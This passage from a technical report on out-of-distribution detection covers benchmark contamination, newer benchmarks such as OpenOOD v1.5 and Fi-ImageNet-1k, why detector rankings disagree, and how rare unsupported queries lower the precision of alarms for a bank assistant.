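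OOD test sets can also contain ID images. If 20% of a set's images show ID classes, a perfect detector with the usual threshold accepts 95% of those, so its FPR95 is 19%. Balachandran reports that the researchers who made NINCO found that more than half the images in some widely used sets showed objects from ID classes.

### What newer benchmarks fix

By 2022, many standard tests had become too easy to show which detector was better. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) noted that a fine-tuned vision transformer could distinguish CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers with an AUROC above 99.5%. They also objected that researchers chose OOD datasets fairly arbitrarily and had no measure of which ones were near the training data. When they generated images that resembled the training data but belonged to none of its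 classes, leading detectors did consistently worse.

OpenOOD v1.5 fixes several of these problems. It reports near-OOD and far-OOD separately, and each near-OOD group includes a dataset from the same source as the ID data, which reduces differences in style. For the CIFAR tests, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 scene photographs that overlapped with ID classes. They also made sure that the training outliers share no classes with the test outliers. In the first version of OpenOOD, some classes appeared in both, so a method trained on outliers could learn to recognise the test classes.

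For ImageNet, the near-OOD group combines SSB-hard and NINCO. People checked NINCO's 5,879 images by hand, which largely solves the contamination problem, but strong models now do well on NINCO.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) built a harder set from ImageNet's own labelling errors. It started with 2,597 validation images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any ImageNet class. Two annotators examined each image using a language model's description, a reverse image search and examples of similar classes, and a third joined them when they disagreed. They confirmed 655 images as OOD. Another 962 showed an ImageNet class after all, and 980 remained ambiguous, so even careful people often can't tell whether an image is OOD.

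The table gives FPR95 for EVA02-L, an image encoder fine-tuned on ImageNet. For each OOD set, Rozumnyi and colleagues report the best of 21 scores.

| OOD data | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% |
| NINCO | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% |
| SSB-hard | 33.1% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

The new images come from the same collection as the ID data, so a detector can't rely on a change of source. The people who first labelled ImageNet also mislabelled them, so they are harder than most inputs a deployed system would receive. ImageNet's training set probably contains similar errors. If so, the encoder learned to treat some of these objects as known classes.

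Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested frozen encoders with a trained linear head.

| Encoder | Training on ImageNet | Parameters | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA02-L | Fine-tuned | 305 million | 65.0% | 84.2% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | Fine-tuned | 198 million | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| DINOv3-7B | Linear head only | 6.7 billion | 64.4% | 81.0% |
| DINOv2-g | Linear head only | 1.1 billion | 68.7% | 77.5% |

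The frozen DINOv3 has the best FPR95 and the fine-tuned EVA02-L has the best AUROC. The 0.6-point difference in FPR95 means little, because with 655 images each figure has a margin of error of almost 4 points. The figures are also optimistic, since the researchers chose the detection score that worked best for each encoder on the test images. For DINOv3, the second-best score was 2.8 points worse. Because DINOv3 has 22 times as many parameters as EVA02-L and different pretraining data, the comparison can't show what fine-tuning would do to either encoder.

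### Why detector rankings disagree

A fair test needs several scores, partly because no score is best in every setting. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared detectors on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, using the same network architecture and no outliers for tuning. Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN, a variant of MSP that rescales the logits and slightly alters the input, on 12 of the 16 pairs. With only a tenth of the ID training data, it beat ODIN on three. They attribute the reversal to the difficulty of estimating the covariance matrix from few examples.

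They also constructed two-dimensional examples to show that the disagreement isn't just an accident of implementation. In one, the OOD points lie far from both the ID data and the boundary between the classes. The classifier is therefore very confident about them, and MSP has an AUROC of 0%, while distance to the nearest training point has 100%. In the other, the OOD points lie close to the boundary, near a few unusual ID points, and MSP reaches 100% while distance reaches only 32.5%.

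OpenOOD v1.5 found similar reversals in real networks. ASH alters a network's activations before computing an energy score. It had the best far-OOD AUROC on ImageNet among the scores tested without retraining, at 95.7% compared with 90.2% for kNN. On CIFAR-10, kNN did better, at 93.0% compared with 78.5% for ASH.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros Olivares and Brockmeier, November 2025) compares rankings of OOD scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and on a fine-tuned vision transformer. It uses four ID datasets and sorts the OOD sets into near, middle and far by their distance from the ID data in CLIP's features. It then uses statistical tests to identify groups of scores that tied for best.

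Scores based on output probabilities were best at finding the classifiers' mistakes on ID images. For larger shifts, VGG-13 worked best with scores that use neighbours, typical class features or distance to the decision boundary. GradNorm, which uses gradients, and the error from reconstructing features with kernel principal component analysis were the most consistent scores with the transformer.

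Claros Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that the encoder's features matter more than the score. Their results support choosing the score again after changing the encoder. But the study can't measure the effect of fine-tuning, because it has no frozen transformer and its two networks differ in architecture and pretraining as well as training. The researchers also did not fully check whether the transformer's pretraining data contained the OOD classes.

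### How many alarms are real

AUROC and FPR95 do not depend on how common OOD inputs are, but the share of alarms that are correct does. Suppose the bank receives 1,000,000 questions, of which 1,000 are unsupported, and sets the threshold to accept 95% of supported ones. The detector then rejects 5% of the 999,000 supported questions, which produces 49,950 false alarms. With an FPR95 of 10%, it also flags 900 of the unsupported questions. Only 900 of the 50,850 alarms, or 1.8%, are correct.

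This problem doesn't show up in benchmarks because they contain far more OOD inputs. OpenOOD v1.5 pairs 45,000 ID images from ImageNet with 49,000 OOD images from SSB-hard. In that test, a detector with the same FPR95 would raise 2,250 false alarms and 44,100 correct ones, so 95% of its alarms would be correct.

A better encoder hardly helps if the threshold stays the same. If fine-tuning reduced the bank's FPR95 from 10% to 0%, the detector would catch all 1,000 unsupported questions, but only 2.0% of its alarms would be real. If it caught 900 unsupported questions, it could reject only 900 supported ones, or 0.09%, for half its alarms to be real. The bank should therefore compare the encoders at the false-alarm rate it can tolerate. Measuring such a low rate takes a lot of data, since 1,000 held-out supported questions would produce fewer than one false alarm on average.

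The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on what happens after an alarm. Asking the customer to rephrase is a minor inconvenience, so a high rate may be acceptable. But if a member of staff spends a minute on each of the 50,850 alarms, the work takes about 850 hours.

### What each choice costs

The table assumes that the bank's assistant already runs a frozen encoder for other purposes.

| Cost | Frozen encoder | Fine-tuned encoder |
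|---|---|---|
| Labels | None for a label-free score | Usually the intent of every training question |
| Training | One pass over the ID data, plus fitting the score | Many passes, repeated for each seed and held-out split |
| Storage | The score's data | The score's data, plus a second model or an adapter |
| Delay per question | The score only | A second pass, unless the new encoder replaces the old one |
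| Adding an intent | Update the score and threshold | Often retrain, then recompute all features and refit the score |

Qwen3-4B has 2,560 features, so a Mahalanobis matrix takes about 26 megabytes at 32-bit precision. Storing the features of CLINC150's 15,000 training questions for kNN takes about 154 megabytes. A second copy of the four-billion-parameter model takes about 8 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. Even ReSCOPED adds only a few milliseconds per question.

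Frozen features are also cheap to update. A label-free Mahalanobis detector can keep the number of examples n and two running sums, A = Σ zᵢ and B = Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ, from which

μ = A/n

C = B/n − μμᵀ + λI

When the bank adds an intent, it runs only the new questions through the encoder and adds their contributions to n, A and B. It can subtract the contributions of a discontinued intent in the same way. It then has to set the threshold again on current questions.

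With a fine-tuned encoder, the bank could also add the new intent's features without retraining. But the encoder learned to separate only the old intents, so the new intent's features may overlap with those of an old one. Testing the updated detector would show whether the bank needs to retrain the encoder.

### Do OOD scores answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that better testing won't fix the underlying problem, because neither distance scores nor output-based scores estimate the probability that an input came from another distribution. Across 14 ImageNet models, output-based scores had an average FPR95 above 60%. They also gave high uncertainty to ordinary ImageNet photographs that contain objects from several classes. When those photographs alone were used as ID data, AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6.

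Li and colleagues extend the criticism to density models, which estimate how common an input is in the ID data. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is OOD rises with the ratio

p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)

A density model estimates only the ID density, which is the denominator in the ratio of OOD to ID density. In one example, ID data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD data follow one with mean 2 and the same variance. A perfect model of the ID density flags values far from 0 in either direction and reaches an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model with its mean far below 0 treats larger values as more anomalous and reaches 0.921.

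The wrong model does better only because it happens to favour the correct direction. If the OOD mean were −2, its AUROC would be 0.079, while the correct model would still reach 0.855. Someone who doesn't know where the outliers will fall therefore has good reason to use the ID density. Using the ID density alone assumes that outliers are spread evenly over the feature space, and what counts as evenly spread depends on the encoder.

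The argument is strongest against classifiers trained only on the ID classes. Pretraining on broad data weakens it, and Li and colleagues agree that such pretraining usually helps. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested frozen models trained on images and text, and their results suggest that the features can contain enough information even for very hard images. Like CLIP, these models compare each image with a list of class names. With only the ID names, SigLIP2-g, one of these models, had an FPR95 of 71.8% at best. Adding the correct names of the OOD classes reduced it to 6.0%.

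No real detector has those names in advance. When a language model suggested classes similar to each ID class, FPR95 was 51.3%. The features held most of the needed information, but someone still had to specify what to detect, which supports Li and colleagues' main point. Balachandran found the same gap in 19 tests without leaks, where a classifier trained on outliers separated them well and detectors fitted on ID data did not match it.

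Training on outliers doesn't fully solve the problem either. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as an extra "unseen" class. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but often accepted hamsters and mice. In another test, outlier exposure lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on images with a changed style or quality, because it had trained the classifier to make less confident predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

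Li and colleagues therefore advise developers to decide first whether they want to reject shifted inputs or handle them correctly. The choice matters in one of their own examples, where they count it as a failure when a model trained on one set of sentence pairs accepts pairs from another set, SNLI. Both sets use the same three labels, so a user might well want the model to accept the SNLI pairs.

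OpenOOD v1.5 offers a way to test for this by adding corrupted photographs, drawings and newly collected images of known classes to the ID test set. All the methods performed much worse on this expanded set. The bank could do the same with misspelled and slang versions of supported questions, and count each one the detector rejects as a false alarm.
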